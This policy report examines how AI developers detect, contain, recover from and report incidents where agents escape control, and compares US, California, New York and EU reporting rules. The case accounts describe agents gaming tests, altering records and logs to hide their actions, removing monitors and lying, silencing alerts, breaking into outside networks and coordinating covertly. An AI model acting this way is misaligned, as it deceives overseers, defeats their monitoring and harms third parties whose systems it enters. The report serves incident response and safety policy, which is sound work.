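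The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the four levels leave out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other systems. The objection is fair because an agent may do harm without breaking a rule at any single step. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, told NIST that an agent could slowly collect data, credentials and influence through actions its permissions allow. Account logs, which the agent does not write, might reveal the pattern.

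According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems for monitoring because there is too much data for researchers to sift. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating*, citing Axios, reports that in September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them failed attempts or harmless. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

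The agencies warn developers not to depend on AI monitors alone. They want developers to keep monitors and logs out of the agents' reach and to treat anything a monitored model writes as a possible attack on the monitor. Two cases that OpenAI disclosed five days after the practices appeared show why. In one, described in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a user's code and denied it when the user asked. In the other, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol silenced alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an old instruction not to send the team messages. Each agent had permission to edit the system that was supposed to report on it, so neither needed to defeat that system technically.

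Staff then have to decide what an alert means. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a true alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and to evaluations, whenever the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Under this rule, staff have no reason to wait for certainty before pausing, but they still have to recognise a true alert. The rule would have stopped the June run only if staff had considered it an overstep in itself for agents to use a server as a message board.

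### Stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

Once staff or an automatic rule confirms that an agent has overstepped its limits, the developer should shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. It should then preserve evidence before repairing anything, because repairs can destroy it. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, for example, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. A guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident*, recommends recording the exact versions of the model and the test. It also recommends writing down what the agent did separately from any theory of why, because otherwise the first plausible explanation tends to become the official one.

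In an ordinary intrusion, investigators copy disks and logs. The agencies also ask developers to keep the following, as far as the investigation needs them:

- **The model's weights**, so that investigators can run the same model again. Its outputs vary, so they may need many runs to see the behaviour once.
- **Checkpoints**, the copies of a model saved during training, which can show when the behaviour first appeared.
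- **Reasoning records**, which can show whether the agent had noted that an action lay outside its task.
- **Rejected actions**, the attempts that a control blocked. An agent that broke one rule may have tried to break twenty.

This is a lot of sensitive material. National Law Review advises companies to decide in advance how keeping it fits with their privacy and data retention rules, since otherwise lawyers will be arguing about it during the incident.

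The developer next needs to establish the facts. The agencies want people to verify the important ones and models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. The agent's own account is weak evidence. Scientific American reports that in AISI's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged its actions. A model from the same family may miss the same problems as the agent or accept the same shortcuts. Using a different family reduces that risk but probably does not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried refused to read its attack logs, so a developer should find out in advance which outside model will read its own. Running an openly available model on the developer's own machines also avoids sending the logs to a competitor.

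A developer must look for other agents with the same tendency, in addition to the search for other machines with the same flaw that an ordinary response team would do. If the fault lies in the weights, every copy of the model has it, and versions trained from that model may have it too. If the fault lies in the test environment, an unrelated model placed there may also overstep its limits. The search should therefore cover everything that shares either the model or the environment. This requires an accurate inventory, which OpenAI seems to have lacked in July, when it took nine days to find the last running version of its prototype's family.

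### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

Isolating a single machine may not be enough, as the NIST workshop warned, because a credential usually works from any machine and whoever holds it can carry on elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute makes the strong claim that if an agent is compromised, so is every account whose credentials it holds. Eurasia Review imagines a military logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop while a second agent, to which it had delegated some of the work, keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

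Events in July bear the workshop out, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of the company's repairs to one server.

However, an agent's decisions come from a model, and in these incidents the model was running on the developer's own computers. If the developer stops the model, the agent can take no new actions, whatever credentials it holds. AISI both ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting the unusual traffic. The workshop's warning applies fully to a developer that cuts off the machine where the agent's tools run but leaves the model running. Stopping the model does not deal with programs the agent has already started, credentials that another agent could find, or any copy of the model running somewhere else. Such a copy would be the most serious of these problems, and the agencies give particular attention to the copying of weights and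 the unmonitored running of models.

OpenAI's newest control is Control Room, a central service for stopping models, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. When someone stops a job, Control Room refuses permission, and the model stops answering within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests to the models it covers fail too, so an agent gains nothing by attacking it. These claims are OpenAI's own. The design also works only if no model runs outside it, which OpenAI says it checks continually.

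Credentials need separate treatment. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop's participants called for "authorization-scoped containment", which means containing everything the agent had permission to use instead of a machine. The developer would have to quickly list every account the agent could have touched and cancel access to all of them. An executive at the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that the company had found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Those were attackers in ordinary intrusions, but there is little reason to expect agents to be slower. TechRadar points out that the agencies' practice covers only credentials under the developer's own control.

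### Does detection lag behind containment?

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that developers tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what their models can do. If so, stronger containment is of limited use, because developers cannot contain an incident they have not detected.

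In the most precisely timed incident, stopping the agent took about ten times as long as noticing it. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. The response was also slow on 19 July, when OpenAI's responders had an alert for five and a half hours before they began stopping the test.

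Verma's argument fits the incidents that no live monitor caught. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and according to TechRadar nobody detected it for 72 days. Anthropic's earliest break-ins went unrecognised for months. Known cases like these probably understate the problem, since undetected oversteps are not counted.

An alert is only part of detection, because the developer must also find out what its agents are doing. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* estimates that OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's announcement, to fully understand what its agents were doing. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, concludes that attacks by agents are difficult to detect and attribute, and calls for detection standards.

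The Institute for Security and Technology's own earlier work is less one-sided than Verma's argument. The institute ran exercises in April and June 2025 around a loss of control at an AI developer, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response both lagged well behind the models. Response still lagged well behind in September 2026. Control Room may have changed that, at least at OpenAI, where a stop now takes 35 seconds, while an alert takes 15 minutes. Verma's argument therefore describes December better than it would have described the summer.

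AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay generally sceptical of alarm about AI, argues that known methods would have prevented the breach at Hugging Face. But it predicts that those methods will fall behind more capable agents unless companies invest in better ones and organise themselves to use them.

### Restricting a model already on release

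A developer can stop a training run without troubling anyone outside the company. Withdrawing a released model may cut off hospitals or energy companies that have come to depend on it, which makes staff reluctant to act. The idea of a graded response comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, who proposed five kinds of restriction:

- **Users:** block particular people or groups.
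- **Frequency:** cap how much the model can produce in an hour.
- **Functions:** filter its outputs or remove a feature.
- **Uses:** prohibit high-stakes applications.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model from the market, or even destroy it.

Developers can combine different kinds of restriction. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time, and people use them for espionage and political destabilisation. The company restores the old limit but exempts pre-approved customers in critical services. It lifts the restriction months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards. Restrictions work quickly only if the company has prepared them, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what will trigger them and who has the authority to act, allow for restrictions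 in customers' contracts, and arrange fallbacks.

These options were proposed largely to address misuse, and a control incident changes which of them help. If nobody told the agent to overstep, there may be no offending user to block. Removing the agent's tools would usually help more, because a model that can only write text cannot break into anything by itself. Capping how often the model can be used limits how much damage an agent can do before someone notices. Full withdrawal makes sense when the harm is severe and can arise even when an approved customer uses the model properly, or when the developer cannot tell which narrower restriction would work.

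Later work has changed the scheme. The US agencies add steps beyond restricting access, such as cancelling the agent's credentials and checking similar agents. They also ask developers to preserve weights for investigators, which rules out destroying the model straight away. OpenAI took a middle course with its prototype. It deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most capable models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of the three.

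None of these measures work for a model that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models because the developer cannot enforce restrictions on them.

### Recovering, and recovering during training

Before agents run again, the developer should rebuild its systems from verified copies, repair or report the flaws the agent exploited, and test every monitor, log, limit and shutdown mechanism. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Having the agent repeat the task is not a substitute, because it may act differently.

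Replaying an incident tests only the route that the agent took. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian summary of the practices, stresses that developers must find the root cause as well as fix the flaw. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests once it had repaired the server. But according to Tom's Hardware, the company's later report found that training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, which repairing the server could not correct.

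If the incident happens during training, the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which has no counterpart in ordinary cyber response. The recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

The easier risk to see is that training reinforces the misbehaviour. If an agent cheats its way to a correct answer and the scorer rewards it, the next update makes the model slightly more likely to cheat. If the developer then stops the run, patches the server and resumes from the latest checkpoint, the model keeps that increased tendency. The developer can instead return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and withdraw the reward from every attempt that involved cheating, but it loses the training done since that checkpoint.

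Penalising a model during training whenever a monitor flags its misbehaviour can teach it to conceal the misbehaviour rather than stop. The monitor's scores look the same in either case. To tell the difference, a developer can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. If the first monitor's alerts fall and the second's do not, the model has probably learned to evade the first monitor.

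Corrective training can also create new problems. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. A developer that has retrained its model should therefore repeat its wider safety tests, not just the test the model failed.

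In the last step, leadership decides whether to resume and records the decision and the remaining risk. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and it resumed on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, The Insider reports. Others could in principle check that the models are disconnected, but a developer's confidence is harder to check, and commercial pressure may lead a developer to become confident too soon.

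### An invented incident, from alert to restart

In a hypothetical case, a developer is using reinforcement learning to train a model to repair broken software. The developer runs 400 copies at once, each told to change only the program it was assigned. At 02:10 on a Friday, one copy uses a decoy password. The developer's policy treats any use of the decoy as confirmation that a copy has overstepped, so software stops that copy's run and pauses the other 399.

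The on-call engineer checks the network logs, which no agent can alter, and finds that traffic is still going to a partner company. It comes from a small program that the agent started on another machine before it was stopped. She shuts the program down and cancels the account it was using. She has the team copy the weights, checkpoints, logs and rejected actions before rebuilding anything, and the developer informs the partner that morning.

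The reasoning record shows that the agent could not repair its program, so it altered a test file in the partner's system to make the broken program pass. The partner's logs confirm this. A model from another family reads the remaining transcripts and finds five more runs in which the agent did the same, and 31 in which a control blocked the attempt. Staff read all of these, along with a random sample of the others, and find a seventh case that the model missed. They rewrite the model's instructions and have it read everything again, and it finds no further cases.

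The earliest attempt was on Tuesday, and the scorer had rewarded all seven successful attempts. The team restores Monday night's checkpoint, discards those rewards and moves the test files somewhere no agent can change them. The team leaves the monitor's alerts out of the reward.

Leadership should want to see the following before it agrees to restart:

- Independent logs show no activity from the paused runs, and the partner has found and removed everything they left in its systems.
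- The repaired controls block the recorded actions of all seven runs and raise an alert each time. They also stop other routes that staff have devised.
- Staff can stop a live batch of agents within the time the policy requires, and the batch stops automatically when they switch off the monitor.
- The restored model rarely or never oversteps when the team gives it impossible repairs in a sealed copy of the environment, and a monitor that played no part in training agrees.

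The final item can prove the least, although it sounds like the most important. If a model never oversteps in *n* independent trials, its true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such trials, the rate could be 3 in 1,000, and a developer doing 4,000 runs a day could see 12 oversteps daily. Anthropic's first three incidents came from about one run in 23,500. The team would need about 70,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that rare. The case for restarting therefore has to rest mainly on evidence that the controls will catch and stop the next attempt.

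If that evidence is good, leadership restarts the work with 40 copies instead of 400, no outside network access and an engineer on shift. It records that the model may still look for ways to cheat, and that another use of a decoy will stop the work again. But if the partner is still searching its systems, the developer should wait to restart, even if all the developer's own tests have succeeded.

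## When an incident must be reported outside the company, and to whom

After stopping its agents and securing its evidence, a developer has to decide whom to tell. It should clearly start with the owner of any system the agents entered. Deciding when to tell a government is harder, because that depends on how serious the incident is, and developers have no agreed way to measure it. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that companies' safety frameworks (the policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards) had no consistent approach to escalation and, in particular, no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm.

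### How an escalation trigger works

An escalation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a higher level of response or notice to outsiders when met. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to design a full set of them in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They ask when an incident in one country needs an international response, but a company deciding whether to notify its own government faces much the same questions. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws and incident rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear power, and kept eight. An assessor works through the eight in order, then escalates the incident, alerts other countries to it, or discards it.

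An example shows how the criteria apply together. Suppose a Californian developer is testing a new version of a model it already sells in the United States and Europe. Staff have told an agent to speed up a delivery-planning program. On Monday, the agent breaks into a French haulier's network. It copies the records of 2,000 customers in France and Belgium to a rented server, then deletes the entries in the developer's log that record the transfer. Staff discover this on Tuesday, stop the agent and call the haulier. Nobody is hurt.

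The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and how confident they can be of that. Here, the developer's records justify high confidence. If the haulier only suspected this, confidence would be low, but the assessor would keep the incident open and look for more evidence.

Next come three conditions that call for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed:

- The system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
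- Someone or something has copied out the weights of a model that could seriously help people do harm, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system.

Gomez and colleagues take the idea from international health rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without first judging how bad the outbreak is. The word "confirmed" matters in the shutdown condition because a developer that believes it has stopped every copy, but has no reliable list of what was running, cannot confirm that it has. OpenAI was arguably in this position in July, while versions of its prototype were still turning up.

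The haulier's case meets none of these conditions, so the assessor turns to severity. The framework borrows a five-level scale, and reaching level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") in any single category of harm is enough to escalate. A leak of 2,000 customer records would probably rate a 2 or a 3.

A less severe incident can still escalate because of how it spreads. The assessor first asks whether people in two or more countries have already suffered harm. If not, the assessor asks whether harm is still spreading towards a border and whether stopping it needs another country's help. The haulier has customers in both France and Belgium, so this incident escalates. The test seems too easy to meet, because read literally, it sends a small leak that affects two countries to international coordinators but can discard a larger one that stays inside one country. Requiring a minimum level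 of harm would fix this.

If all the customers had been French and the copying had stopped, the assessor would move on to reversibility. Gomez and colleagues divide this into four layers: whether people can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its earlier technical state, and restore what society has lost, such as trust in an institution. Each layer gets a value *D* between 0 (fully reversible) and 1 (fully irreversible). If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that layer and for both restoration layers, because people can't repair a system they can't direct.

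The total impairment is *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost per affected party, *N* the number of parties, and *C*ᵣ the cost of restoring a workable state. Suppose each leaked record costs €100 and the haulier spends €100,000 rebuilding its network. On Tuesday nobody knows who else has downloaded the records, so the assessor assumes the worst case, *D* = 1, and *I* is €300,000. A week later the rented server's logs show that outsiders took at most 5% of the records, so *D* falls to 0.05 and *I* to €110,000.

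The formula illustrates the idea. For the first decision, Gomez and colleagues use only the worst-case value of *D*, and revise it as evidence comes in. They draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974, about environmental damage, that when an outcome is uncertain and may be permanent, it is worth giving up some benefit now to be able to choose later. An assessor can later lower an incident's rating if it was too high, but may lose the chance to contain the incident if the rating was too low.

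This argument is persuasive for a missing copy of a model, but less so for ordinary break-ins, because almost every break-in looks potentially irreversible on its first day. If companies reported them all as emergencies, authorities would soon stop treating them as emergencies. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce people's confidence in the process.

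### Where the criteria are weakest

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents and on variants of each. Five of the original incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The severity scale worked worst for manipulation and psychological harm. The two cases of this kind were mass-produced sexual deepfakes and mental-health crises among chatbot users. Neither reached level 4 in any category, although some of the chatbot users had died. Both were escalated only because the harm crossed borders.

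A related but broader problem is that the scale's underlying definitions for loss of control are still immature. Only one of the ten cases was classed as loss of control. In that case, an agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and the framework produced an alert. The paper dates from April 2026, before the summer's break-ins, so nobody had tested the criteria on anything like them.

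The scale is also awkward for control incidents because it measures harm that has already happened. One test case was a database left open on the internet that held about 1.5 million access tokens for an AI agent platform. Researchers found and reported it within hours, so it scored 2 or 3, but it could have scored 4 or 5 if a criminal had found it first. The scale would underrate the Hugging Face breach for the same reason.

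The framework is also meant to catch small incidents that add up. If two incidents share a cause and fall within a set period, the assessor rates their combined harm. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar way of using the systems, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. These periods look too short for control incidents. Anthropic recognised its April break-ins only in late July, after the first two periods would have expired. Gomez and colleagues concede that evidence may arrive after a period has closed and that their framework has no way to reopen it. EU rules for banks, which they cite as a precedent, use six months.

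### What the US agencies ask developers to report

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices in October 2026. Practice 8 covers affected parties, practice 9 covers government and practice 10 covers the public. Although these three come last, the agencies intend developers to follow them throughout an incident.

Under practice 8, a developer notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited. According to the National Law Review, this includes parties that were not the final target. If the agent in the example had reached the haulier through a software supplier's account, the developer would also notify the supplier. The developer should also give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the companies that provided the evaluation or the infrastructure. The transcripts could save a victim a lot of work. Hugging Face, for example, had to reconstruct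 its intruder's actions from its own logs.

Under Practice 9, the developer first meets its legal duties, which may include reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA and law enforcement. It then voluntarily reports what it knows about control incidents and near-misses to two specialist centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on the systems it compromised. An ordinary breach report would identify which of the haulier's servers had a weak password, but would leave out what matters to anyone else who trains agents, which is that an agent with a routine programming task had broken into another company without authorisation.

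The Vanguard USA reports that under Practice 10, developers should share details with the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. This sets no deadline, so a developer that wants to wait can usually find a reason why publishing now is not feasible.

Lawyers may also slow down reporting. A National Law Review article notes that the practices do not mention legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. To preserve that protection, the article advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. But a company that gives its analysis to a victim, who may be about to sue, may lose the protection for that analysis. The developer can instead keep the raw records separate from the lawyers' assessment and send the victim the records at once, since logs and transcripts do not generally become privileged just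 because a lawyer has asked for them.

The practices are voluntary, but the same authors expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. A developer that ignored practice 8 might therefore face no regulatory action but still have trouble defending its conduct in court.

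The contents of a report are still undecided. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's May workshop wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice announcing the workshop's findings, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Congress may set a deadline for some companies before that work is finished. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

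### What the law requires

Three sets of rules already deal specifically with incidents involving the most capable models: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but it describes how a developer can meet binding duties under the EU AI Act.

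| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is reportable | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Largely the same events as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
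| Near-misses | Not as such, though the deception clause requires no harm | As in California | No separate report; they feed into the developer's own risk assessments |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
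| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None under the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
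| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for the AI Act duty, 2 August 2026 for fines |

New York passed a broader law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and amended it before it took effect, so older summaries of it are out of date.

California defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Gomez and colleagues observe that this leaves a wide gap between a catastrophe and the many smaller events that might still deserve attention. The EU's "serious" harm falls somewhere in that gap, but except in cases of death, nobody has said exactly where.

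The harm requirement is a particular problem when a dangerous model's weights are stolen, because the developer knows about the theft but may never learn what the thief did with them. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only after it has led to death or injury, when a report is least useful. Developers see the hazard but not the harm, and those who could assess the harm never see the event that caused it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They argue that it justifies mandatory reporting, because the developers who see the hazard also have the least incentive to report it voluntarily.

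The EU's definition has a different weakness because it calls for a legal judgment. During an incident, an engineer cannot tell from a log whether there has been an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights." Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins beforehand. For a leak of personal data, the stand-in might be a set number of people whose records an agent has copied.

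The deadlines also start at different moments. In California, the clock starts at discovery of the incident, in New York when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and in the EU when the developer learns that its model was involved. None of these deadlines starts while the evidence sits unread in a developer's files, as Anthropic's did. A short deadline therefore does not make detection faster, and could even give a badly run company a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents.

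### One incident under all three

The haulier's incident produces a different answer in each place, even though nobody disputes the facts.

Most of California's definition plainly does not apply. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights. The developer did lose control of its agent, but this caused no death or injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause might apply. The agent deleted log entries that would have exposed it, which looks like a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's monitoring, and the test was not designed to elicit that behaviour. But the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. One developer might reason that a model willing to break into companies and hide the evidence plainly meets that standard, while another might say that copying 2,000 records shows nothing about catastrophic risk. The developer makes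 the first judgement itself, and if it decides that the clause applies, it has until the Wednesday two weeks later to report.

Once New York's law takes effect, whether the incident must be reported there would depend on the same judgement, but the developer would have less time to report afterwards. It would have 72 hours from deciding that the clause applies, so if it took ten days to decide, the report could arrive on the thirteenth day. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have been more likely to cover the incident, because it included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

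The EU is the most likely to require a report. An agent that breaks into a company's network and copies its customers' data has probably caused a serious cybersecurity breach, which gives the developer until Sunday to report it. The developer could argue that the breach was not serious. It could also argue that the rules do not cover the version it was testing, because the legal duties apply to models on the EU market, even though the Code covers a model's development as well as its release. This second argument would be weak here because the developer already sells an earlier version in Europe. It would be stronger for a pure research prototype like OpenAI's.

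Small differences in the facts would change these answers. If the agent had left the log alone, California and New York would require nothing. If it had found a way into the haulier's network but not used it, none of the three would require a separate report. If the break-in had disabled a dispatch system and a driver had died as a result, all three would require one.

The haulier has its own legal duty to notify the regulator by Friday, because EU data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to do so after it learns that someone has taken personal data. This deadline is shorter than the one for the company whose agent broke in, and the haulier depends on that company for most of the facts.

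### A proposal for compulsory national-security reports

A stricter system would require companies to report incidents even when no one has been injured. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, presents Apollo Research's proposal for a mandatory US scheme. The scheme would cover only extreme threats, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and loss of control. Ortega argues that these threats could soon resemble the worst cases in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, which could each kill thousands of people in a short time. The proposal is therefore modelled on existing US incident rules for those fields.

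The scheme has three phases. In the first, the developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model to the public. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It divides a broad claim into narrower claims that evidence can support. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot usefully assist cyberattacks. One supporting claim would be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit a flaw in a realistic setting. The developer would back that claim with test results.

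An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. Suppose a customer with no security background uses the model to find a serious flaw in a water company's software, and reports the flaw responsibly. No harm has occurred, but the supporting claim is now doubtful, so the developer must report the incident. This definition covers near-misses without a separate rule. It also covers more events for a more dangerous model, which needs a more detailed case with more claims.

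In the second phase, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency may coordinate emergency containment. In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause, with wide access to the model and relevant documents and some access to the model's internal workings. It can then require all relevant developers, not just the one that reported, to improve their security and safety procedures, much as one plane crash can lead to a rule for every airline.

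One drawback of this definition is that developers write the claims. A company that claims, in detail, that its agents will never enter systems outside their task must report every time one does, while a company that makes only a vague claim about "acceptable risk" can argue that a single break-in does not weaken it. The scheme would reward vagueness unless the agency can reject a poor case before release. The definition could also produce too many reports, because "any event" could include every published trick for getting around a model's safeguards, and the agency would need a way to sort these.

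Aviation also separates investigation from rule-making. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, so investigators can say that a rule was inadequate without criticising their own work. Ortega's scheme appears to give both jobs to a single AI agency, which might find it harder to say that a rule was inadequate.

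For control incidents, the scheme's larger limitation is that it covers only publicly released models. It leaves out most of the 2026 break-ins, and OpenAI's prototype would have had no national security case to weaken. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write these cases for internal use. After the summer of 2026, that extension looks more urgent than the original proposal.

### How much to report, and how soon

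Most disagreement about reporting rules is over what companies must report and how soon. The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions of reportable events and enough time for companies to analyse an event before reporting it. Others, including Ortega, want companies to report near-misses and to give first notice within a day.

There is a good case for narrow reporting rules. Tens of thousands of possible incidents were under investigation in September. If developers had been required to report each one within 24 hours, engineers would have spent their time on paperwork and the authority would have struggled to find the important reports. Early accounts are also often wrong about an incident's scope, and a company that faces penalties for inaccuracy will have its lawyers remove anything uncertain.

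The argument for reporting near-misses is that they give warning while there is still time to act. Aviation and the chemical industry have long used them as a source of safety information, and aviation also tries to avoid assigning blame so that people will come forward. Gomez and colleagues find that no binding AI law requires near-miss reports as such. If OpenAI had been required to report the message board its responders found in June, an outsider could have asked, before the breach of Hugging Face, why the test was still running.

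A broad duty to report might not have worked, because the on-call staff apparently considered the event unimportant and so were unlikely to report it. Such a duty helps most when the company has recognised a danger but would rather keep quiet. When the company has missed the danger, the duty has to name specific events that staff must report whatever they think of them, such as agents communicating through a channel that nobody intended. This also supports narrow definitions, but ones based on warning signs instead of injuries.

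Much of the dispute about speed disappears if the first notice can be sent before the analysis is finished. Under the EU Code, the developer sends a short initial report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. The developer could at first report only that an agent has entered an outside network, that staff have stopped it, and that they do not yet know what it took. This gives the FMF its time for analysis while keeping the authority informed. It would work better if the law also exempted honest mistakes in the first notice from punishment.

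The number of alerts is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues would send an alert about a near-miss only if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. This would exclude most failed attempts, but it depends on whether an assessor can imagine how bad the harm could have become.

Developers could report unusual changes in the rate of minor events instead of reporting each one. Gomez and colleagues propose this for psychological harm, borrowing from financial regulators, who expect some fraud every day and step in when losses exceed an agreed level. The same method would suit agents' blocked attempts to exceed their limits. If a developer normally sees 20 attempts per 10,000 runs and the figure rises to 60 after a new round of training, it should report the increase to the authority, even though every attempt failed.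 Developers would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt, because otherwise a company with better monitoring would appear more dangerous than one that detects fewer of its agents' attempts.

### What the victims get

The Mitiga executive who wrote about the October practices in TechRadar complained that they give developers steps to follow but offer none to victims. This is largely fair, because the agencies address organisations that train or test agents. A hospital or haulage company that finds someone else's agent in its network can learn from the practices what the developer should do, but not how to recognise the agent, find its owner or remove what it left behind.

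The agencies could reply that they wrote for the people best placed to prevent these incidents, and that prevention helps potential victims most. Practice 8 also offers victims more than SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code do. All three direct reports to a government body, and their reporting duties don't require the developer to tell the company its agent broke into. Other laws or a contract may require this, but a victim that an agent picks during a test will rarely have a contract with the developer.

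Practice 8 lacks a deadline. Developers can meet a short one, since Anthropic needed only three days in July. Without one, a victim may wait months, as the Australian government did. Requiring developers to notify victims within 72 hours of identifying them, with whatever facts they have, would be a modest change. It would also give the haulier in the example a better chance of reporting accurate information by its own deadline.

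## How developers share incident information with one another

Under the reporting laws, an incident's details go to governments, but none of these laws requires anyone to warn another developer that may be about to run the same test on a similar model. Zaheed Kara observes in GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Developers rely on the news and voluntary arrangements instead. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has run one such arrangement among six companies since March 2025, and a larger alliance proposed another in August 2026.

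### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

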